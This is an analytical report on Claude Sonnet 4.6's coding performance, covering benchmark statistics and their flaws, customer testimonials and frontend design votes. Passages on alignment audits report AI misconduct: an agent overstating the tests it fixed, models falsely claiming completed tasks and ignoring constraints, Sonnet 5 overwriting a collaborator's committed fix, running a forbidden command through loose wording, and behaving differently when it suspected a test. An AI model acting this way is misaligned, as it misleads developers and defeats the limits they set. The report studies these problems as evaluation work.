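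Some runs began with an ordinary request, like one sent to a colleague. Others began with a "delegation contract" that listed the goal, the files the agent could change, the commands it could run and the evidence it had to report. Four trial runs also required a fixed report template. Schmalbach checked the results with tests that the agents never saw. When the task was to write tests, he deliberately broke the program to see whether the new tests would detect the faults.

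All 64 runs passed, and no agent changed a file outside its task, even when the request set no formal limits. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both had perfect records, so the tasks were too easy to distinguish a cheap model from a mid-priced one, let alone Sonnet 4.6 from Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had little reason to overstep, because nothing blocked the straightforward solution.

The contracts changed the agents' reports more than their code. After an ordinary request, only 7% of reports listed the changed files with reasons, and none mentioned known limitations. With a contract, those shares rose to 93% and 80%. Reviewers' average rating of the evidence in each report rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. Agents given a contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Contracts improved Sonnet 4.6's reports less than Haiku 4.5's, because Sonnet 4.6 already wrote better reports without them.

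These findings bear on honesty because a report can mislead by omission as well as by false statements. One agent wrote that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. Its code was correct, and the hidden tests could not have caught the error in its report, but two of the three reviewers did. Developers who want to know what an agent left unchecked should ask explicitly.

The reviewers were copies of Sonnet 4.6 and could have favoured reports written in their own style. This bias should not have affected the comparison much, because they didn't know which kind of request had produced each report, but it makes the absolute ratings less reliable. Schmalbach acknowledges that the most important next step is to repeat the test with human reviewers.

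In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 a more demanding task. He provided a 926-word specification for a coding agent and asked the model, in one short sentence, to implement all of it in a single Python file. The specification covered the program's commands, its handling of errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, produced a working program that needed no manual corrections. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification and request, and it successfully wrote another version of itself.

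This is a good example of following many requirements at once, which is closer to real development than counting sentences, but it is a single case. Monperrus checked both programs by hand against a specification he calls simple, and he leaves open whether the method would work for a specification ten or a hundred times longer. He reports that earlier or smaller models produced broken or incorrect programs but does not say which models, so the result can't be credited specifically to the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

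### How Sonnet 5 compared

Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Sonnet 5 show where Sonnet 4.6 had room to improve. Anthropic again used one AI model to probe others in simulated situations, some of them in working Claude Code environments, and a second model to judge the results. It ran about 1,450 scenarios twice each. Sonnet 5 ignored explicit constraints significantly less often than Sonnet 4.6 and was less reckless with its tools. It also falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often, made up missing inputs less often, and was more likely to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour.

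Anthropic cautions that scores from this audit are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the testers choose. They don't measure how often Sonnet 4.6 falsely reported success in ordinary work, though its rate in the audit was high enough for the next model to improve on it measurably.

MASK, a separate honesty test, measures how often a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or system prompt pressures it. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13.3% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 9.8% and Sonnet 5 in 3.1%. The questions aren't about code, but the result fits the impression from the coding scenarios that honesty was where Sonnet 4.6 lagged behind Opus 4.6.

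Anthropic also ran a test closer to programming, in which models analysed data with code that handled errors badly, for instance by recording a broken measurement as zero, which distorts the average. A good model would correct the figures or warn the user. Models that failed usually identified the problem but reported the misleading numbers anyway. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8, then a recent flagship, but better than earlier models.

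Sonnet 5 may have improved less than its test results suggest. In about 6% of the audit sessions, its output included a statement that it might be in a test, significantly more often than with earlier models, and some of its good behaviour may have depended on that. In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, thezvi also objected that Anthropic had compared the new model's alignment mostly with Sonnet 4.6, and would have preferred a comparison with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's comparison is more useful for judging Sonnet 4.6, though.

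While reviewing Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic found that some familiar faults remained. The model sometimes added features nobody had requested. In one session, it overwrote a collaborator's committed bug fix without asking, on the grounds that the changes weren't "real". In another, it ran a certain Python command despite instructions forbidding its "arbitrary" use, reasoning that the word left some leeway.

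## Coding benchmarks and how to read them

Coding benchmarks measure whether a model completes a task, not how it does so. Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 on every coding benchmark for which Anthropic's system card gave both scores. On the two best known, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored slightly below Opus 4.5, even though Claude Code users preferred it to Opus 4.5 in 59% of comparisons.

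### How a task becomes a pass or a fail

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each began as a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the developers' change, and has to write its own fix. The tester then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group failed on the old code and should now pass, while the other passed before and should still pass if the fix hasn't broken anything else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets credit only if every test passes.

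Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that the model completes by typing commands in a terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. Many tasks involve more than editing code. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists 20, including modernising a COBOL program (rated easy), administering a mailing-list server (medium) and repairing the OCaml language's memory management (hard).

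Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2, the harness that comes with the benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus-2 as a loop that sends keystrokes to a persistent terminal session. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several attempts at the whole set.

Anthropic published these results in the system card, along with two more specialised tests:

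| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.6% | 77.2% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| OpenRCA | 27.9% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 34.9% |
| CyberGym | 65.2% | 29.8% | 51.0% | 66.6% |

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 solved about 398 of the 500 problems, 12 more than Sonnet 4.5, six or seven fewer than Opus 4.5, and six fewer than Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, it solved about seven more tasks than Sonnet 4.5 and between five and six fewer than Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.5 by less than one task.

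A developer might care more about failures. Sonnet 4.5 failed 114 of the SWE-bench problems and Sonnet 4.6 failed 102, about a tenth fewer. On Terminal-Bench, failures fell by about a sixth.

The gains were much larger on the specialised tests. OpenRCA contains 335 software failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace. The model searches 68.5 gigabytes of logs and other monitoring records to work out which component failed, when and why. Sonnet 4.6 found the full cause in about 93 cases, compared with 43 for Sonnet 4.5, but still missed nearly three-quarters of the failures. Anthropic calls the benchmark a simplified proxy because it doesn't heavily test failures that spread through long chains of services. In CyberGym, the model reproduces known security flaws in open-source software from a general description. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often as Sonnet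 4.5.

Sonnet 4.6 also scored 75.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. This suggests that the model's ability extends beyond Python, but it doesn't show an improvement over Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic gave no score.

### How much of a gap could be chance

The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench are a small sample of the work people do in a terminal, and another 89 of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The formula used above for preference rates gives a 95% margin of error for Sonnet 4.6 of

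$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.591 \times 0.409}{89}} \approx 0.10$$

or about ±10 percentage points. Anthropic ran every task five times, but that hardly narrows this margin, because the repeats use the same 89 tasks. The margin matters less when comparing two models, since an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both scores.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.1 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and was probably better at these particular tasks. It made five attempts at each task, or 445 in total. If Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 as often, chance variation between runs could plausibly have shifted the difference by at most 6.5 points. The size of the improvement on other terminal work is much less certain. The 0.7-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 amounts to about three attempts in 445, which is too small to show which model was better.

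SWE-bench Verified has more tasks, but luck affects its scores too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on it from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. They concluded that a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be noise.

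Anthropic averaged many runs, which reduces random variation in the scores, but the system card gives the number of trials as 25 in a footnote to the results table and 10 in the section on SWE-bench. The discrepancy affects the comparison with Opus 4.5, which led by 1.3 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about ±1.3 points with 10 trials each and ±0.8 with 25. Opus 4.5's lead is therefore borderline with 10 trials and fairly secure with 25. Sonnet 4.6's 2.4-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 exceeds the margin either way.

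### Settings that move the scores

Anthropic ran SWE-bench at maximum effort, but the default setting for developers was high effort. The published score may therefore be a little better than the model's everyday performance, though more effort did not always help. The OpenRCA score of 27.9%, slightly ahead of Opus 4.5, came from high effort. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4%, slightly behind Opus 4.5.

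A different prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench Verified score from 79.6% to 80.2%. It told the model to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", to write its own tests before attempting the problem, and to look for root causes. The gain is three problems in 500, which could easily be chance, and a developer would have to pay for the extra steps. Anthropic used the lower score in its main results table, which was the fairer choice.

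Terminal-Bench scores also depend on computing resources. A model may choose the right commands and still fail because the container runs out of memory or the task reaches its time limit. Anthropic guaranteed each task the processing power and memory the benchmark specifies, and ended a run only if it used more than triple that amount. It kept the standard time limits. A tester who strictly enforced the specified limits might get a lower score from the same model.

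The harness can also cause failures. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 in June, it switched from the Terminus-2 harness to mini-SWE-agent. Because of how Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish, it had run out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at the second-highest effort setting.

The system card is also unclear about whether Sonnet 4.6 was thinking during Terminal-Bench. The results table labels the score "default thinking", but the text describes a run with "no thinking budget", and a chart caption says "no thinking". "No thinking budget" could mean that thinking was unlimited, but the caption suggests that it was off. The text also treats an unset effort level as maximum effort, although Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as the default. If thinking was off, the 59.1% score probably understates what the model could do.

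### Scores from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI lists Sonnet 4.6 at 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both lower than Anthropic's figures. Its SWE-bench scores for other companies' models can also be lower. For example, it lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 73%, compared with 76.2% in Anthropic's table. Different testing conditions probably explain much of this. But Epoch AI also shows a four-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where Anthropic shows 1.2 points, so the two models may have been less evenly matched than Anthropic's figures suggest.

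Epoch AI's page lists Terminal-Bench scores of 80% for Opus 4.6 and 53% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of this gap probably comes from the harness. Epoch AI takes the scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where anyone can pair a model with an agent of their choice, and lists only the best pairing for each model. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Anthropic's test with Terminus-2, so a better agent raised the same model's score by about 15 points. That is nearly twice the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. Developers may have put less work into agents for Sonnet 4.6, whose best listed score is below the one Anthropic got with the standard harness.

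CursorBench tests models on real coding tasks in the harness of Cursor, an AI code editor. Sonnet 4.6 scored 49%, compared with 63.8% for Opus 4.8, a later flagship. The benchmark is closer to ordinary use because some of its tasks come from Cursor's own developers and some from outside traffic.

### Why users could prefer the model with the lower score

Neither SWE-bench Verified nor Terminal-Bench directly measures overengineering or instruction following, two areas where Anthropic said users rated Sonnet 4.6 above Opus 4.5. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a search box that fails on accented letters. One model changes three lines, while another makes the same change, adds an unrequested settings page, and falsely reports in its summary that it ran tests. Both would pass on SWE-bench, but most developers would prefer the first.

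Some SWE-bench problems may reward doing more than the task asked for. In one, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers a single fault in a function, but the tests also check repairs to two others. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and failed anyway. It found tests of this kind in about 26 (18.8%) of 138 problems it audited. Sonnet 4.6 solved six or seven fewer problems than Opus 4.5, so a stricter reading of requests could in principle explain the gap, though nobody has shown that it did.

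The small size of the gap matters at least as much. Imagine that users gave both models new problems, that each model succeeded at its SWE-bench rate, and that their failures were unrelated. The outcomes would be as follows:

| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Only Sonnet 4.6 succeeds | 15% |
| Only Opus 4.5 succeeds | 17% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 68% |

If users always chose the working solution, and split evenly when both models succeeded or both failed, Sonnet 4.6 would win just over 49% of comparisons. To reach 59%, it would have to win about 64% of those ties. That seems achievable for a model that writes tidier code and follows the request more closely. In practice, the models would tend to fail on the same problems, so even more comparisons would be decided by something other than correctness.

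The same arithmetic implies a preference rate of only about 51% for Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5, far below the 70% that Anthropic reported. Its higher SWE-bench score therefore explains very little of the preference for it over either model. Terminal-Bench scores explain only slightly more, since they would imply about 54% against Sonnet 4.5.

Benchmark tasks may also differ from users' own work. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that existing terminal benchmarks often diverge from developers' real workflows and that a high score may not show competence at routine tasks. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 14 points higher than Opus 4.5, a very different result from SWE-bench. Opus 4.5 was therefore not better at every kind of technical work, and users whose tasks suited Sonnet 4.6 could have preferred it simply for that reason.

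A skewed sample of users may have inflated the 59%, but it probably doesn't explain all of the preference, since users also preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5 in blind votes on Code Arena.

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark measures some of what users care about. Its 150 tasks are based on real changes to open-source projects, such as fixing connection bugs in a Python web framework. Besides running hidden tests, it grades whether the model wrote the required tests of its own and avoided approaches the project's maintainers had ruled out. Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.1%, so by this stricter standard it was still a long way from writing code that maintainers would accept, though users may have found it tidier than earlier models.

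### Doubts about the tests themselves

Six days after Sonnet 4.6 came out, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from a larger set. It said it was abandoning the benchmark because many of the remaining tests were faulty and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data.

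To check the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that names the function something else will fail.

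That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Sonnet 4.6 failed about 102 problems, and flawed problems may have caused many of those failures. A difference of six or seven problems between two models is hard to interpret when so many of the hardest problems are flawed.

OpenAI's evidence on training data is also strong. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of at least some original solutions. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI competed with Anthropic, whose Opus 4.5 had the highest score at the time, but it reported the same issue in its own GPT-5.2.

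Seeing a solution in training doesn't necessarily raise the score by much. Anthropic later tested this for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, by filtering out problems that its models seemed to have memorised. Pass rates stayed stable however strict the filter was, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the model's gains.

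Later scores make the disagreement harder to resolve. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system cards, lists 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the answers or become better at predicting what a project's maintainers would want, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic. The test can no longer separate the best models when they score 95%.

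SWE-bench Verified still gives a rough idea of ability, and a model that scored 50% in early 2026 would have been clearly worse than Sonnet 4.6. But a difference of one or two points is poor evidence that one model is better than another. The case that Sonnet 4.6 was a better programmer than Sonnet 4.5 doesn't depend on this benchmark, because the gains on Terminal-Bench, OpenRCA and CyberGym were all larger.

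Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faults of its own. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presented it as a harder and better-checked replacement for the first version. One task in the first version required downloading a YouTube video and could become impossible whenever YouTube changed its defences against bots. Version 2.1 still had to fix 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine depended on outside software or websites that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. In another, the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected a different one. After the fixes, Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1%, although the model was the same.

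### What Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored

Because the tests keep changing, only scores from the same version are comparable. Anthropic's two system cards allow these comparisons between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5:

| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.0% | 80.4% |
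| FrontierCode v1 | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| CursorBench | 49% | 61.2% |

Sonnet 5 was better on all six. Its 5.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is more than twice the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement, uses larger changes across several files and has shown fewer signs of leaked answers. Sonnet 5 gained a similar 5.1 points there, so its gain on the older test is less likely to have come mainly from memorized answers.

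The Terminal-Bench comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5, because Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at a higher effort setting than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 59.1% on version 2.0 to 67.0% on version 2.1, but Anthropic had changed the harness and the benchmark's makers had repaired the tasks, so the rise doesn't show that the model improved.

Comparing scores from different system cards can mislead in the same way. Opus 4.6 beat the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 in every coding comparison between the two in the Sonnet 4.6 system card. Yet Sonnet 4.6's 58.1% on SWE-bench Pro is higher than the 53.4% listed for Opus 4.6 in *Section 6*. Anthropic published those two scores in different system cards and may have used different settings.

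The largest relative gain was on FrontierCode, where Sonnet 5 scored more than twice as high as Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also did much better on ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program's source code from the finished program and its documentation. Over five successive sessions, Sonnet 4.6's code passed between 52% and 74% of the hidden tests, and Sonnet 5's passed between 76% and 86%. Sonnet 4.6 evidently had more room to improve on long projects and code quality than a reader would infer from its SWE-bench Verified score.

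Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. It gave no score for Sonnet 4.6 on that version. Sonnet 5 had scored 80.4% on version 2.1, so a Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. The Terminal-Bench team now raises the first digit of the version number whenever a change to the tasks or their resources requires rerunning every model.

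The 60-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 may also exaggerate the difference in coding ability. In the Terminal-Bench team's own run of version 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Opus 5, and sometimes hit the time limit or the output length limit. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and said that doing so might have helped.

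## What early customers said, especially about frontend code

Anthropic named frontend code and financial analysis as areas where early customers' reports on Sonnet 4.6 stood out. Benchmarks like SWE-bench can't confirm the frontend reports, because a page can pass every test and still look bad.

An automated test of a sign-up form can fill in the fields, press the button and check that an account now exists. It will pass even if the button is pale grey on white, or if an error message covers the field the user has to correct. Software can detect some of these faults, such as low-contrast text, but people have to judge whether a page looks crowded or dated. LMArena wrote that correctness is "only part of what defines real development" in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, which introduced Code Arena and its public votes on websites.

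Appearance is also hard for models because they set colours and spacing in code and can't see the result unless the harness gives them a screenshot. Repaint's *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Tokens* describes design decisions as hard to get right from code alone.

### Five testimonials about code

Alongside its claims of more polished design and fewer rounds of revision, Anthropic published fifteen customer quotations, five of them specifically about code:

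| Subject | What the customer reported | Compared with | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend pages and data reports | "Perfect design taste" and far less hand-holding | Anything it had tested before | Impression |
| iPhone code for Rakuten AI | Closer to the specification and better structured, in one attempt | Other models it had tested | Tests mentioned, no results |
| Fixes in large codebases | Strong resolution rates (the share of problems fixed) and consistency | Nothing specific | Rate mentioned, no figure |
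| Finding bugs in code review | A meaningfully smaller gap to Opus | An unspecified Opus model | Impression |
| Complex app builds and bug fixes | "Frontier-level results" | More expensive models | Impression |

None of the five gave a number, although customers in other fields did. Box, which sells document storage and management, reported a 15-point gain over Sonnet 4.5 on questions that need heavy reasoning, and another customer reported 94% on an insurance benchmark for computer use. Those figures are hard to check without the tests behind them, but they at least indicate the size of the reported improvement.

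Only one of the fifteen quotations is about visual design, so Anthropic's remark that customers "independently" noticed the improvement is based mostly on comments it did not publish. That quotation supports the claim about fewer revisions, since a model that needs less hand-holding should need fewer corrections. But the customer didn't name the earlier models or count the corrections.

A more specific testimonial came from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which praised the model for using "modern tooling we didn't ask for". That fits awkwardly with Anthropic's claim that Claude Code users found the same model less prone to overengineering. A team whose app must run on older iPhones, for example, might have to remove the new tooling. Whether an unrequested addition is good judgement or overengineering depends a lot on the project, so the trait is difficult to assess from testimonials.

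The code-review customer said the smaller gap to Opus let it run more reviewers in parallel without spending more. At equal token use, five Sonnet 4.6 reviewers cost the same as three Opus 4.6 reviewers. If reviewers miss bugs independently and each Opus reviewer finds half the bugs in a change, three Opus reviewers will together find 87.5% of them. Five Sonnet reviewers will find 83% if each finds 30%, and 92% if each finds 40%. A modest improvement in the cheaper model can therefore make it the better choice. In practice, copies of the same model tend to miss the same bugs, so the gain from adding reviewers would be smaller, and extra reviewers also raise more false alarms.

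The customer who built complex apps said Sonnet 4.6 was becoming its "go-to" for deep codebase work that had previously needed more expensive models. That is a somewhat stronger endorsement than Anthropic's, which still recommended Opus 4.6 for refactoring a codebase. Cursor was more measured, rating the model better than Sonnet 4.5 on longer tasks but below Opus 4.6 for intelligence, according to Latent Space's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), a round-up of launch-day reactions.

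### What the customers had at stake

Anthropic chose which quotations to publish, so customers with poor results were unlikely to appear among them. Many of the quoted companies sell products built on Claude, so their praise for the new model also advertises those products.

Customers can find it hard to switch from Claude to another model, as Anthropic's *Rocket generates agency-grade websites from a single prompt with Claude* illustrates. Rocket had built its website generator on Claude Sonnet 4. Its chief executive, Vishal Virani, reported constant feedback from users that "the designs look outdated". The company considered using a different model for design, but found that it would lose the code quality it had spent months optimising with Claude, so it decided to improve the designs with Claude instead. A company in that position has a reason to praise the next Claude model, but it also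 knows the old model's faults well and should notice if they are fixed.

Rocket's users were satisfied with the substance of what the product built but unhappy with how it looked, so an earlier Sonnet model could evidently be good at substance and weak at design. Early customers of Sonnet 4.6 who were used to that weakness might well have noticed even a moderate improvement.

The app-building company bolt.new has an automated system that tests models on build quality, bug fixing, codebase understanding and design aesthetics, according to Anthropic's account of early access to Opus 4.6. Scores from tests like these for Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, along with the prompts, would have been far more useful to developers than the word "perfect".

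### Bubble's launch post and the replies

Bubble, whose software lets people build apps visually instead of writing code, gave a fuller account. In *We're launching Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an Anthropic partner*, posted on the day of release, product manager Cory Torres Bishop reported that the quality of generated interfaces had improved most. Torres Bishop wrote that Sonnet 4.6 attempted more ambitious layouts, made better style choices and produced cleaner output than the models Bubble had used before. Torres Bishop gave dark mode as an example, where the model handled layering and contrast more thoughtfully, and credited it with great "taste".

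Bubble was hardly a neutral judge, since its team had given Anthropic technical feedback on the model before release and the company was deploying Sonnet 4.6 as a launch partner. But the post included screenshots, so readers could form their own view.

One of them, replying to the post, thought "great taste" was an overstatement. The sample screens looked dense, busy and like designs from about 2015 or 2016, the user wrote, and lacked common modern features such as toggles and floating elements. To this user, Bubble's old ready-made components seemed better put together. The user still considered the output an improvement, because the previous model had never managed to build a "selector", a control for switching between options. Another user tried Sonnet 4.6 in Bubble a few times and found the results nowhere near as good as those from Figma Make, a rival tool.

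The company and its critic disagree less than they seem to, since both thought the new model was better than the old one. That is enough for Anthropic's summary to be strictly accurate. They differed over whether the result was good by 2026 standards, which customers may easily overlook when they compare a model with its predecessor.

Bubble is also an imperfect test of the model's frontend code. Its AI agent builds in Bubble's own visual language, so the result on screen depends on the components Bubble provides. The critic acknowledged some faults came from Bubble. The comparison with Figma Make has the same problem because it compares two whole products.

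The only figure in the post comes from Torres Bishop, who reported that Bubble's agent set up dynamic content, such as text drawn from an app's database, up to four times faster with Sonnet 4.6. That is the best case, and the typical gain is unknown. Anthropic's case study of Bubble has a more informative figure, which is that positive feedback on the editing agent rose from about 70% to about 90%. However, Bubble was comparing Claude with its previous model provider, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of Sonnet 4.6 in particular.

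### Blind votes on generated websites

Code Arena's voters, who had no product to promote, gave Sonnet 4.6 a clear lead over Sonnet 4.5. This result is closer to a test of the frontend claim than any testimonial is.

Both models work on a visitor's request as agents, creating and editing files, and the visitor can try the finished apps before choosing one. LMArena asks voters to consider whether each app works, is clear and easy to use, and matches the request, as well as its design and taste. Apps with errors still go to the voters, as Epoch AI noted of the system's predecessor, WebDev Arena. A high rating therefore reflects both looks and function, and the rating alone doesn't show how much of Sonnet 4.6's lead came from design.

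Chance explains little of that lead. LMArena, now called Arena, added the model to the ranking on 20 February, three days after its release (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In snapshots based on about 600 to 6,100 votes, the rating was always between 1512 and 1524. At about 6,100 votes, the margin of error was about ±9 points.

Sonnet 4.6's 135-point gain over Sonnet 4.5 on Arena's frontend tasks was more than four times as large as the gain from the next release. In July, Arena (2026) announced that Sonnet 5, with thinking on, had scored 29 points above Sonnet 4.6, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Sonnet 5 made the larger gain. Customers who singled out frontend work in February were probably noticing a real improvement that the usual coding benchmarks would have missed.

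The comparison is rough. Arena published the Sonnet 5 figure two days after that model came out, when its rating could still change. Arena had also split the ranking on 26 February into single-document HTML pages and larger, multi-file applications built with React, a toolkit for interfaces, and a model might be good at one and mediocre at the other.

Arena also lets any visitor vote, and a professional designer might choose differently. *UI-Bench* (2025) instead had experts compare pairs of websites, collecting more than 4,000 judgements. Ten AI tools had generated the 300 websites from the same 30 prompts. The results predate Sonnet 4.6 and rank tools, each of which adds its own prompts and components to a model, but the same method would work for comparing two Sonnet models in one harness.

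Tests on office work offer some further support. Before release, Artificial Analysis tested Sonnet 4.6 on GDPval-AA and estimated that its work would be preferred to Sonnet 4.5's more than 85% of the time. Latent Space reported that the firm also found the new model's documents and presentations better looking. This fits Anthropic's reference to "visual outputs", which could cover slides as well as web pages. However, Artificial Analysis ran Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, and it used more than four times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5.

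Standards for generated websites then rose quickly. On 4 December 2026, Arena (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first for HTML with 1,854 points and Sonnet 5.5 eighth with 1,748. Opus 4.5 with thinking, which Sonnet 4.6 had narrowly beaten in March, was 79th of 165 models.

### The complaint that the pages look alike

Blind voting can miss repetitiveness, which matters particularly in design. Each voter sees one page from each model, so a model with a single attractive template could win repeatedly. Someone who uses the model every week, or visits many sites built with it, will recognise the template and may tire of it.

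Developers were already making this complaint about Claude before Sonnet 4.6. *How We Escaped the Purple Prison of AI Frontends*, by YouWare, a company that builds websites with AI, describes an "endless sea of purple and indigo" gradients and says Claude Sonnet was especially prone to using the colour, whatever the prompt. YouWare traces this to Tailwind CSS, a widely used styling toolkit whose creator had made indigo its default interface colour. Models presumably learned it from the many sites and code examples that kept the default.

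Anthropic knew about such habits. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, a blog post about the instructions behind Anthropic's design tool, quotes a list of overused features to avoid, including gradient backgrounds, rounded boxes with a coloured left border, and fonts such as Inter and Roboto. Anthropic probably included this warning because the model tended to produce them.

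One developer tried to map the house style systematically in the *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*. Ten prompts each named a type of page, such as a landing page for a coffee shop, and gave no direction on colour, font or layout. Three AI models then judged screenshots of the results, once as a brand critic and once as a frontend developer. The developer called the recurring choices Claude's "design fingerprint". Prompts this bare are the right way to find a model's defaults, but they make its work look more uniform than it would be for someone who described the page they wanted. One of the judges, Opus 4.6, is also a Claude model and may favour the same design choices.

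None of this shows whether Sonnet 4.6 was more or less repetitive than Sonnet 4.5. It may have replaced one set of habits with another. Cosmic, which sells a content management system, compared the two models and noted that Sonnet 4.6 tends to produce magazine-style layouts. A customer could reasonably find such a layout more polished than a purple gradient at first, but tire of it after seeing it in many projects.

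How much it matters that sites look alike depends on the page. A familiar layout helps staff using an internal stock-control screen, but a restaurant that wants to stand out has a problem if its site resembles its neighbour's. Developers can ask for a particular style, and Anthropic publishes a guide to prompting for frontend aesthetics whose example code uses Sonnet 4.6. Colours and fonts seem easier to change than layout. When Repaint asked Lovable, an app builder that gives its model a ready-made set of styles, for a therapist's website, the result had fewer glaring colour mistakes but much the same layout as before.

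## Availability in Claude Code, Amazon Bedrock, Perplexity and other tools

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on all Claude plans, in Claude Code, through its API and on all major cloud platforms on the same day. Several other companies added it to their products that day. How developers accessed the model determined how they paid, how much text a session could hold and which harness ran the model.

| Route | How the developer paid at launch | What else the route changed |
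|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude subscription, or per token | Anthropic's own harness and choice of default model |
| Claude API | Per token | The developer supplies the harness and chooses the settings |
| Amazon Bedrock | Per token, to Amazon | Choice of region, Amazon's access controls |
| GitHub Copilot | Premium requests from a monthly allowance | GitHub's harness; companies had to enable the model |
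| Kiro | Credits, at 1.3 times the base rate | Paid plans only, two regions |
| Perplexity | Perplexity subscription | Answers based on web searches |

The code editor Zed (2026) added Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February for developers who supplied their own API key. These developers paid Anthropic for the tokens, while Zed provided the harness. Heroku (2026), which hosts applications, added the model to its managed AI service a day later.

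### Defaults and switching in Claude Code

Claude Code added support for Sonnet 4.6 in version 2.1.45, released on launch day, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The entry for that version includes no new default model. The default Anthropic announced for Free and Pro users applied to the claude.ai chat app and Claude Cowork, its tool for general office work.

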